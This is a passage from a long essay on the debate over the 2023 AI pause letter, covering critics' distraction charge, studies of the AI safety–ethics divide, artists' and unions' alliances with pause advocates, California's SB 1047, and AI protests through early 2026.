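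More than 250 people signed, including Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor. At least five of them had also signed the pause letter: Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Roman Yampolskiy.

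## The pause advocates' replies and the tests of the distraction charge

The Future of Life Institute replied to its critics on 31 March 2023, the same day that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors issued their joint statement. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether their letter meant that they were unconcerned about present harms, and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, harm to workers, weapons and environmental damage. They pointed to measures they had supported, including the European Union's AI Act, and argued that present and future risks were not mutually exclusive concerns. The letter mentions neither discrimination nor environmental damage, so the institute had in effect granted part of the critics' complaint within three days of the letter's release.

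### Hype, thresholds and funders

In reply to the charge of hype, the staff wrote that they assumed AGI was possible and might come sooner than many expected. They conceded that they could be wrong but argued that the consequences would be profound if they were right. For readers who still thought AGI was hype, they cited dangers that did not depend on it. In 2022 researchers had shown that a drug-design model could propose biochemical weapons instead, and a news report had linked a person's suicide to conversations with a chatbot. Both cases involved existing models, which the pause would have left in use.

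They also answered Margaret Mitchell's question about what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". They wrote that most researchers accept total training computation as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every training run above some threshold, but they did not propose a number. They conceded that the other reforms they wanted would take longer than six months, but did not say whether the pause should last longer too.

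The institute's staff said they had written the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organizations. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. The institute did not mention any groups of migrants, gig workers or artists, who the joint statement said should have a say.

Max Tegmark had already argued that a citation implies agreement with only one sentence. In response to the wider criticism, he told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously. He also remarked that year that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. The two positions are consistent if present harms matter but rank lower, which is roughly what the critics suspected. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter cited, complained to Reuters that lesser risks do not get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".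 She found it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed a letter warning of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. She also said that Twitter's plan to charge researchers for data had directly affected her laboratory's work on misinformation. In this case a signatory did hinder work on a present harm, but through charges for data rather than warnings about extinction.

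Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, told Bender on Twitter that the institute was not longtermist. Bender challenged him to reveal the institute's funders and to stop publishing "alarmist open letters". Some of the institute's funding was already public, and Reuters corrected its story to call the Musk Foundation a major donor, not the primary one. Brakel's denial is harder to assess, because a person can fear extinction without being a longtermist, as Katja Grace had argued, and the institute never published a statement of its philosophy that outsiders could check.

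The political scientist Josh Gellers sided with the institute the same day. In *Open Letter, Closed Minds*, Gellers (2023) argued that nearly every AI ethicist would accept the letter's claim that AI poses profound risks, and that the critics were attacking the people behind it. He then attributed the critics' behavior to a wish for credit, which is the same kind of argument about motives that he faulted them for making. Gellers was right that the two sides' policy lists overlapped. But the critics had also objected to specific claims in the letter, and their motives don't determine whether those objections are correct.

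A year later, the institute's case sounded more like that of its critics. In *The Pause Letter*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), one of the institute's founders, wrote that the AI companies had not paused and had "if anything" sped up, and accused them of putting profit above people. Aguirre did not use the word "extinction" and instead listed misinformation and impersonation, mass automation, terrorist weapons and extreme concentration of power as dangers. Aguirre also complained that corporations face little legal liability when people misuse their systems, for example to make deepfake pornography. The 2023 letter had demanded liability without naming the companies. Aguirre wanted investment in narrow, controllable systems that solve specific problems instead of ever larger ones, which is close to the advice that Gebru and Torres gave in the same year. Aguirre's list of dangers still left out discrimination,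 the workers who filter data and energy use.

### PauseAI and the argument for a common remedy

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, and its members held their first protest that month outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The institute had gathered experts' signatures, whereas PauseAI recruited volunteers to demonstrate and write to politicians. It therefore needed reasons that would motivate people outside the AI laboratories. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead a separate American organization, PauseAI US, gave the fullest account of what those reasons could be.

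Elmore described PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to halt frontier AI training "for whatever reason they may have". A skeptic had told her that extinction seemed very unlikely but that misinformation, plagiarism, job loss and climate costs were real worries, and had asked how PauseAI would appeal to someone with those views. She answered that its members already included artists angry about copyright, actors who wanted control of their digital likenesses, climate activists, and diplomats concerned with inequality between rich and poor countries. Her own main fear, like that of most of the movement's leaders, was extinction. But she argued that when people do not understand a powerful technology, they should stop making it stronger, whichever outcome they fear most. She said a pause would help with both sets of concerns, so they were not competing, and she called the quarrel between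 AI ethics and extinction risk "silly".

The argument works for harms that grow with each new generation of models. A halt would save the energy that new training runs use and delay programs that imitate artists and actors better than existing ones do. But as Narayanan and Kapoor had objected, a halt would do little for someone whom a facial recognition system misidentifies today. Coalition members who support the same remedy can also have different priorities. If a government offered a limit on training but no protection for artists, Elmore and an illustrator in the coalition could reasonably disagree about whether to accept. This tension was behind later arguments in the movement over which allies to seek.

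More than a year earlier, in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (July 2023), Bender had objected to journalists asking her about a split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics", because in her view the two had never been united. Scholars had studied the harms of automated systems for decades, while the people now warning of all-powerful machines came from elsewhere and had not built on that work. She argued that presenting the two as sides of one debate gave fantasies the same standing as documented harms.

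Her history does not refute Elmore, since two groups with separate pasts can still gain from the same law. But it helps explain why an invitation to join a pause coalition could irritate critical computing scholars. They had proposed their own measures years before, and now they were being asked to support a demand that others had already settled on, with their concerns added as one more reason for it.

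### Why people signed the 2023 letter

Critics and journalists mostly assumed that the letter's signatories believed its warnings. For their course paper *Why They're Worried*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked the signatories for their own views. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The Future of Life Institute had personally recruited many of the early signatories, so one would expect them to share its views more than other signatories did.

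Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway because they thought the pace of development was dangerous and a public letter would get attention. Some hoped it would give cautious companies cover to slow down, while others wanted to push regulators or reach the public.

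Their worries resembled those in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Interviewees talked about convincing falsehoods, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs, the environmental impact of large models, abusive conditions for data labelers, and a small group of similar designers whose values shape products for the whole world. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec added that many signatories thought the public had a distorted picture of AI as either an existential threat or a miracle, and hoped the letter would help correct it.

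Struckman and Kupiec's interviews weaken the claim that longtermism drove support for the letter. They do less damage to the distraction charge, and may even support it, because the signatories' reasons had little effect on what readers saw. If people worried about misinformation and jobs signed a text about an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds", the text gained authority from experts who did not share its main fear. The sample is tiny, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged its bias. About three in four of the people they emailed did not contribute, and nobody can tell whether those people feared extinction more or less than those who took part.

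Unlike the critical scholars, many of the signatories interviewed did not blame the companies' staff. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, attributed the race to competition and "incentives toward power", and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely partly because no company trusted the others to stop. Tegmark made the same point to the podcaster Lex Fridman, blaming "Moloch", a monster in a 1956 Allen Ginsberg poem that stands here for pressures that push people into outcomes nobody chose. On this view, an enforced halt would free the companies from a trap, as in the middle row of Grace's game, where each side does best to copy the other. Gebru and her co-authors saw the race as a series of decisions that companies make for profit. If they are right, a company that has to stop training larger models still has the same reasons to underpay workers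 and take people's data.

### Testing the charge on public opinion

The distraction charge is a claim about cause and effect, but for two years after the letter both sides mostly argued about it without measuring anything. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the charge into a chain of premises and questioned each causal link. One version holds that talk of extinction risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and the resulting boom made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, they saw no reason it must distract anyone from present harms. A critic could still make the separate complaint that more investment means more data centers and more exploited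 labor, wherever people direct their attention.

They conceded more about technology executives, writing that one who warns of catastrophe while resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation "certainly has the potential to distract". By 2026 such warnings were also Bender's main target. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms about their own products belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that hides environmental destruction and labor exploitation. Far fewer of those claims are unsubstantiated than in 2023, but her point that the companies have an interest in choosing which dangers the public discusses does not depend on their being unsubstantiated.

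The best evidence so far concerns ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, such as biased systems, or emphasized its possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of danger.

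Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophe but did not lower their concern about immediate harms, which should have fallen if the distraction charge were true of individual readers.

The important result is the absence of an effect, so it matters how small an effect the experiments could have detected. If the participants were divided evenly among the three experiments, and among three or four groups in each, every group had between 900 and 1,200 people. By the usual statistical standards, that is enough to detect a small difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The experiments would almost certainly have detected a large drop in concern about present harms but might have missed a very slight one.

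The experiments do not test the institutional form of the charge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two dangers at once without worrying less about either, but a minister who is deeply concerned about biased welfare systems might still devote the year's only AI bill to catastrophic risk. A few headlines in a single sitting also cannot reproduce years of coverage.

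To test that form of the charge, researchers would need to track grants, bills and press coverage over time and compare them with what would probably have happened without the extinction warnings. The European Union's AI Act is a partial counterexample. The European Parliament passed it a year after the letter, and it restricts some uses of biometric surveillance and places duties on the developers of the most powerful models. But the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, when it mainly covered systems already in use. The Act therefore shows that one law can cover both kinds of danger, but not what lawmakers would have added if nobody had warned about extinction.

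### Measuring the divide between researchers

Researchers' time is also scarce, and two studies have examined how they divide it between AI safety and AI ethics. These fields do not match the two groups in the dispute over the letter. Someone can work on safety for an AI company and oppose any pause, and most papers on fairness do not call for abolishing any system.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard matches that were about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those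 who had written together.

Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one field, a strong preference given that chance alone would produce about half. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with their own side. These three percentages agree exactly if the calculation leaves out every link to an author who has worked on both subjects. The finding is therefore that specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, in a network where 51% of the regular authors have published on both.

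Other results in the study are also weaker than its summary suggests. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of a fragile connection. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still sat on 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific authors. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

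Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism", the word Bender objected to. Their data begin in 2020, so they cannot show whether the fields were ever joined.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how ethics and safety papers treat each other's ideas. Their 1,775 ethics papers were the complete proceedings since 2018 of the two main ethics conferences, and their 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high, so the combinations of high and low scores give four possible relationships.

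| Relationship to the other field | Engages with it | Combines concerns | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers score as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper on keeping a robot reliable in bad weather scores low on both scales because fairness has nothing to do with it. The high percentage is mostly a result of researchers working on specialized topics.

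Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, for example by arguing that fear of future threats obscures harm from existing systems. Safety papers more often present ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing the ethics researchers' arguments. Bender's complaint has some support, since 60% of safety papers never refer to the ethics field and most of the rest only mention it, but 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety.

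Papers that do connect the fields mention discrimination as a danger more often than the disengaged ones (42% to 50%, against 35%), but they propose methods for reducing unfairness less often (18% to 25%, against 30%). These differences were not statistically reliable after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for multiple comparisons. If real, they suggest that authors who try to join the two fields tend to acknowledge discrimination without working on it, much as the institute did in its answers of March 2023.

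The classification is open to dispute. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was only moderate. It became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figure is not an independent check. They acknowledge that they did not study funding, lobbying or social media, and that money may be the main cause of the most hostile exchanges.

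Neither study can show that one field's growth held back the other. Both describe who works with whom and who discusses whom, but two groups could ignore each other and still both be fully funded. Silva and Oduro's count comes closer to testing the charge. It found that the share of papers on safety had overtaken the share on ethics by 2025, but it does not show whether the money and researchers behind the safety papers would otherwise have gone to ethics.

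### Did the 2023 moratorium have broad support?

Roytburg and Miller argue that the two communities share a basic criticism of unrestrained AI development. Their evidence is "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" and the founding of laboratories such as DAIR and Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build a safe superhuman AI. They cite no source for the claim of broad support, and the record contradicts it on the ethics side.

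A 2023 letter asked for a moratorium, but none followed. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including many professors, but Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", rejected its reasoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor called a broad moratorium counterproductive. The FAccT community's statement in June did not ask for a pause, though a few of its signatories had also signed the letter. Bristow and colleagues wrote that some of the "most deeply felt criticisms" of the letter came from researchers working to reduce the risks of AI. Roytburg and Miller count DAIR as evidence of agreement, but DAIR published the joint statement against the letter.

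Not everyone who feared extinction supported the letter either. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

Both sides did have a low opinion of the race between the laboratories in 2023. Bender had called it out of control in the same thread that mocked the letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same agreement in later research. Papers that discuss the race and engage with or combine the two fields largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree about whether companies and governments could make credible promises to slow down and enforce them.

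## Artists and unions as allies, 2023 to 2025

Five weeks after the Future of Life Institute released its letter, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, and the actors joined them in July 2023. Both unions wanted limits on AI, and neither had taken part in the researchers' dispute over extinction risk. Pause advocates saw them as possible allies, but the unions ended their strikes by accepting contracts that fell well short of a halt to training.

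### Consent, pay and limits on replacement

The Writers Guild of America sought limits on AI in scriptwriting rather than a complete ban. According to the guild's summary of its 2023 contract, AI cannot count as a writer. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives writers. On training, the guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids companies from training AI on writers' scripts.

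Under the actors' contract, producers need an actor's permission to make and use a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a voice or likeness, according to *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Producers must describe the intended use, get a separate signature for it and ask again for each new project. When they use a replica in the film they made it for, a principal actor's pay generally depends on how many days the actor would have worked in person. They cannot use replicas to fill the background roles that the contract reserves for people. They may create wholly synthetic performers who resemble no real person if they notify the union and bargain with it.

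These rules put into practice part of what Ruha Benjamin called informed refusal, because they let an actor say no. An actor with little bargaining power may still fear that refusing will lose them the job.

The Human Artistry Campaign began in March 2023 with 40 member organizations and soon had more than 70. They included the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the record companies' trade association, according to *Arts Groups Launch Coalition to Address Impacts of AI* in Associations Now. The campaign wanted developers to license the works they train on, and creators and copyright owners to keep exclusive control over how others use their content.

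A license gives developers permission to train, so artists who won the campaign's terms could earn money from each new model, and a pause would cut off that income. The strike contracts did not slow development either, since a studio could obey every clause of both while the laboratories trained ever larger systems. Demands for licensing and for a pause lead to the same result only where copyright owners refuse to license at all or charge more than developers will pay. The Writers Guild has since moved further toward licensing. According to its *Know Your Rights*, the 2026 contract requires companies that license scripts for training commercial AI to notify the guild in writing and report any payment to writers.

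### Refusal with no pause attached

Many artists have no union contract to bargain over, and some refuse to use generative AI. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for about an hour each between March and May 2024. They recruited on Reddit and Twitter and asked for people with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI. The artists who gave their age were between 20 and 33, and ten of the 15 were trans, non-binary or gender non-conforming. They wrote fan fiction, crocheted, made pots, drew cartoons and designed games, and only one lived mainly from art. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

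Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small and too skeptical to represent queer artists in general. The reasons participants gave are more useful. An illustrator avoided AI tools because developers had built them from other people's work without asking. A fan fiction writer felt guilty about once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept, and called it "almost a type of betrayal". A potter and printmaker had stopped posting art online and did not trust companies to respect an opt-out. Others described how fan communities look for AI images by counting fingers. These searches also lead people to accuse human artists of using AI, and some artists now film themselves drawing as proof.

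Taylor and colleagues connect these choices to critical computing scholarship on refusal, but none of the artists they quote asks for a halt to training. The artists want consent, labels on AI images and better protection for creative workers. One thought a model trained on willingly given work would be more ethical. Several enjoyed the strange, broken images of early generators and regretted that newer ones had become realistic. The interviewers asked about identity, art and experience with AI, so some participants may have held views on a moratorium that they didn't mention. Rather than a moratorium, Taylor and colleagues suggest image models trained on small collections gathered with consent, and a generator that makes a single image a week.

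### California's SB 1047

Hollywood and the AI safety movement first worked together on a large scale in September 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. They would also have had to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and be able to shut a model down, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). The bill did not limit how powerful a model could be. Anthropic, which expected to fall under it, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

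One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had stood by the 2023 pause letter. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors counted among their supporters SAG-AFTRA, the service employees' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and more than 180 artists.

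The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published letters to the governor, including one in which SAG-AFTRA explained its support for SB 1047. The union described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It then cited harms to its own members, including deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, and called the bill "a measured first step". The bill did not directly address either harm. The National Organization for Women also wrote to Newsom, arguing that the disasters experts feared would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account.

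On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors and musicians published their own letter. They thanked Newsom for signing two bills on digital replicas the week before and wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone". The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* noted that the union had never before backed an AI bill outside its own industry. The union was tracking 18 others, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

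People could support the bill without fearing a robot uprising. The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about one "fluff and BS and marketing", which was close to Emily Bender's and AI Snake Oil's criticism of the pause letter. He backed the bill because he thought the industry's billionaires were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them. Holly Elmore's idea that people with different fears can support the same remedy held true here, but the remedy was testing and liability, which required much less of the companies than a pause would have.

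In a joint letter on 19 September, Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, NAVA (2024), and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data. Requesting both bills linked catastrophic risk to artists' complaint about unlicensed copying, though neither bill required developers to ask permission or pay.

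Newsom signed AB 2013 on 28 September and vetoed SB 1047 the next day. He had already signed the two replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires a performer's informed consent for the use of a digital replica, and the other protects the voices and likenesses of the dead. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them" by signing those bills with such fanfare. Whatever his intention, his actions showed a weak point in the alliance, because a governor could meet the artists' own demands and reject the one they shared with the safety groups without losing much support in Hollywood.

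Newsom's reasons for the veto resembled arguments made by critics of the pause letter. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size without considering whether a system was used in a risky setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He added that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had likewise wanted governments to regulate products and their uses. Newsom also contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed. This reversed the distraction charge, because he used laws on present harms as a reason to reject a bill on catastrophe.

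The reasons Newsom gave for his veto were not necessarily why he vetoed the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI, large investors and several Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. In an interview that month, Newsom said of California's lead in AI, "I want to maintain our dominance". Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

SAG-AFTRA returned to its own concerns in 2025, when it sponsored AB 412. According to the union, the bill would require developers to tell copyright owners how they had used the owners' work in training, and would let owners sue developers who did not answer. The Writers Guild of America West also supported the bill.

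### The federal attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz pressed for a version of the ban in the Senate. The ban threatened both artists and safety groups, because both had won state laws or hoped to. The AFL-CIO and the attorneys general of 40 states opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was worried about her state's 2024 law against imitating musicians' voices, led the effort to remove it.

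On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. PauseAI and Encode Justice had helped by phoning voters, but *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* judged that the campaign was mostly the work of policy professionals, not a grassroots effort. The same survey described a separate protest that year, led by ABRACA, the Belgian animation workers' union, and supported by more than 20 other European media and entertainment unions.

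This episode required the least agreement of the three. Participants had to agree only that states should keep the power to legislate, without agreeing on how to use it. A musician could defend a law on voice cloning while a pause advocate hoped for a successor to SB 1047. That successor came in September, when Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Had the ban passed, it could have left SB 53 unenforceable.

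The victory was also temporary, and the coalition has to assemble again each time someone proposes a ban. Republican leaders tried to revive the ban in the annual defense bill and failed, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

Two and a half years after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text. On 22 October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The new text dropped the 2023 letter's six-month limit and its use of GPT-4 as the yardstick. The prohibition would end when its conditions were met, not on a set date, which removed one of the earlier letter's ambiguities. Requiring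 public support also gave people outside the laboratories a say, though the institute did not explain how anyone would measure that support. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", had demanded such a say in 2023.

Tens of thousands of people signed within days. Early signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am, and Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, who had both signed the 2023 letter. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had campaigned for SB 1047, also signed. He said he wanted AI that helps cure diseases and objected to AI that imitates people, preys on children and makes fortunes from advertising, but he did not dwell on extinction.

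Those objections apply more to existing products than to a superintelligence. The institute's preamble listed economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties and dignity beside extinction, so an artist could find a reason there to sign. But the call itself contained nothing about consent, pay, deepfakes or training on copyrighted work. Even a perfectly enforced prohibition would not stop a studio from replacing an illustrator or a voice actor with a system far below superintelligence. The celebrities signed as individuals and did not commit their unions. No government adopted the prohibition in 2025.

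### Whom should the pause movement recruit?

Pause advocates had been arguing about such alliances since their first protests. Charlie Harrison made an early case for approaching artists in *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study of the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Harrison chose this campaign because it had beaten powerful companies over a profitable new technology that had not yet caused an obvious disaster. European governments approved no new GM crops from 1999 to 2002.

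Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, then spent about ten more hours researching social movements to draw lessons for AI. Harrison was much less confident in the lessons than in the history, and disclosed having joined several AI protests. The campaign had united environmental groups, consumer organizations, religious groups and farmers. Harrison drew on other cases for the idea that a law has better prospects when people who think something is wrong ally with people who lose money by it. Such alliances are called "baptists and bootleggers", after the moralists and illegal sellers who both gained from Prohibition in the United States. Artists could be the bootleggers of the pause movement. They were losing work to the same large models that pause advocates feared, and had filed six copyright lawsuits in the United States. If they won, developers might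 have to remove their work from training data, which would make new models harder to build. Harrison suggested that pause groups help artists with publicity and fundraising.

Harrison expected alliance with AI ethics groups to be harder. Campaigners against autonomous weapons or facial recognition have little to gain from a halt to frontier training, since it would not stop either technology. Groups fighting algorithmic discrimination were a closer fit, because a few large companies were responsible for both dangers. But the Algorithmic Justice League had dismissed worries about existential risk as "corporate-funded junk science", and the founder of Data for Black Lives had argued at the Oxford Union against the motion that AI is an existential threat. Harrison concluded that a quarrelsome coalition would do worse than a smaller, united one.

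The conclusion about ethics groups is based on a few public positions, and Harrison did not report asking any group whether it would cooperate on a narrower demand. The conclusion about artists depends on what they would do after winning in court. If they want licenses, as the Human Artistry Campaign did, a victory would make training more expensive without stopping it.

*Go Mobilize* also advised protesters to stop blaming the AI race on "Moloch", the impersonal pressures that Max Tegmark had invoked. Harrison thought that blaming Moloch was both unpersuasive and wrong, because it overlooks the power people have over corporations. Harrison wanted protesters to name the companies and the injustice of a few executives deciding for everyone. Bender and her co-authors had made much the same complaint about the pause letter, but Harrison reached it partly by asking what motivates a crowd.

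Supporters of a broad coalition within the movement also hoped that people who came for jobs or deepfakes would gradually take extinction seriously, much as people who become vegan for the climate often come to care about animals. An organizer at PauseAI's global organization gave up this view after about a year. PauseAI had persuaded the administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with some 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody responded. Its copyright campaigns also got little attention. The organizer now wanted PauseAI to put the threat of extinction first in everything it did, including protests about narrower issues. When members demonstrated against Google DeepMind in 2025 for breaking safety commitments, they included extinction in their signs, speeches and a comic sketch.

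One Facebook group is weak evidence about artists in general, and actors' support for SB 1047 suggests another explanation for the silence. Many actors backed that bill when their union and colleagues asked them to endorse a specific text, which they could do for their own reasons. PauseAI was asking strangers to join a movement whose leaders mostly cared about something else. If this explains the different responses, pause groups have better prospects with artists' organizations than with individual artists. One supporter of alliances reported much common ground with the head of Australia's voice actors' association, including on the need for a public AI safety institute.

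Other critics worried less about recruitment than about the demands a coalition would make. They argued that a group made up of everyone who dislikes AI would drift toward the policies its members care about most. Strict copyright rules for image generators would do nothing to prevent extinction, because nobody expects image generators to cause it. Such rules could even backfire, because the largest companies can afford to license the data they need and had already begun to make deals with rights holders, while independent safety researchers depend on open datasets. On this argument, an alliance with copyright owners could leave frontier development to fewer companies and make it harder for outsiders to study. Pause advocates who care only about stopping the largest training runs could reply that independent safety researchers do not stop those runs either.

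The policy writer Anton Leicht went further in September 2025 and argued against building a mass movement on AI safety. He expected simplistic messages to take it over and unworkable proposals to muddy the policy debate, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Transformer found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, people protesting against a local data center and researchers writing about the singularity, and reported one suggestion that they meet regularly until they find a common aim. SB 1047's supporters had not needed to do this because Wiener and the sponsors had set their aim by writing the bill. A standing movement would have to choose its own aim and decide how to respond when a politician offers to meet one member's demand instead of another's.

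## Joint declarations, marches and walkouts in 2026

In late February 2026 a few hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI organized the march with Pull the Plug, a group founded a few months earlier by Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the crowd at 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterward. The march was small for London, but no AI protest in Britain had been larger. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

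The speakers had different reasons for being there. Maxime Fournes, head of PauseAI's global organization, told the crowd that they came from safety, ethics, labor and art and had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Irina Tavera, its organizing director, warned of autonomous weapons and argued that states could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, a host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time.

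Marchers talked most about the environment, especially data centers and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work and replacing them, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but named extinction as his main worry.

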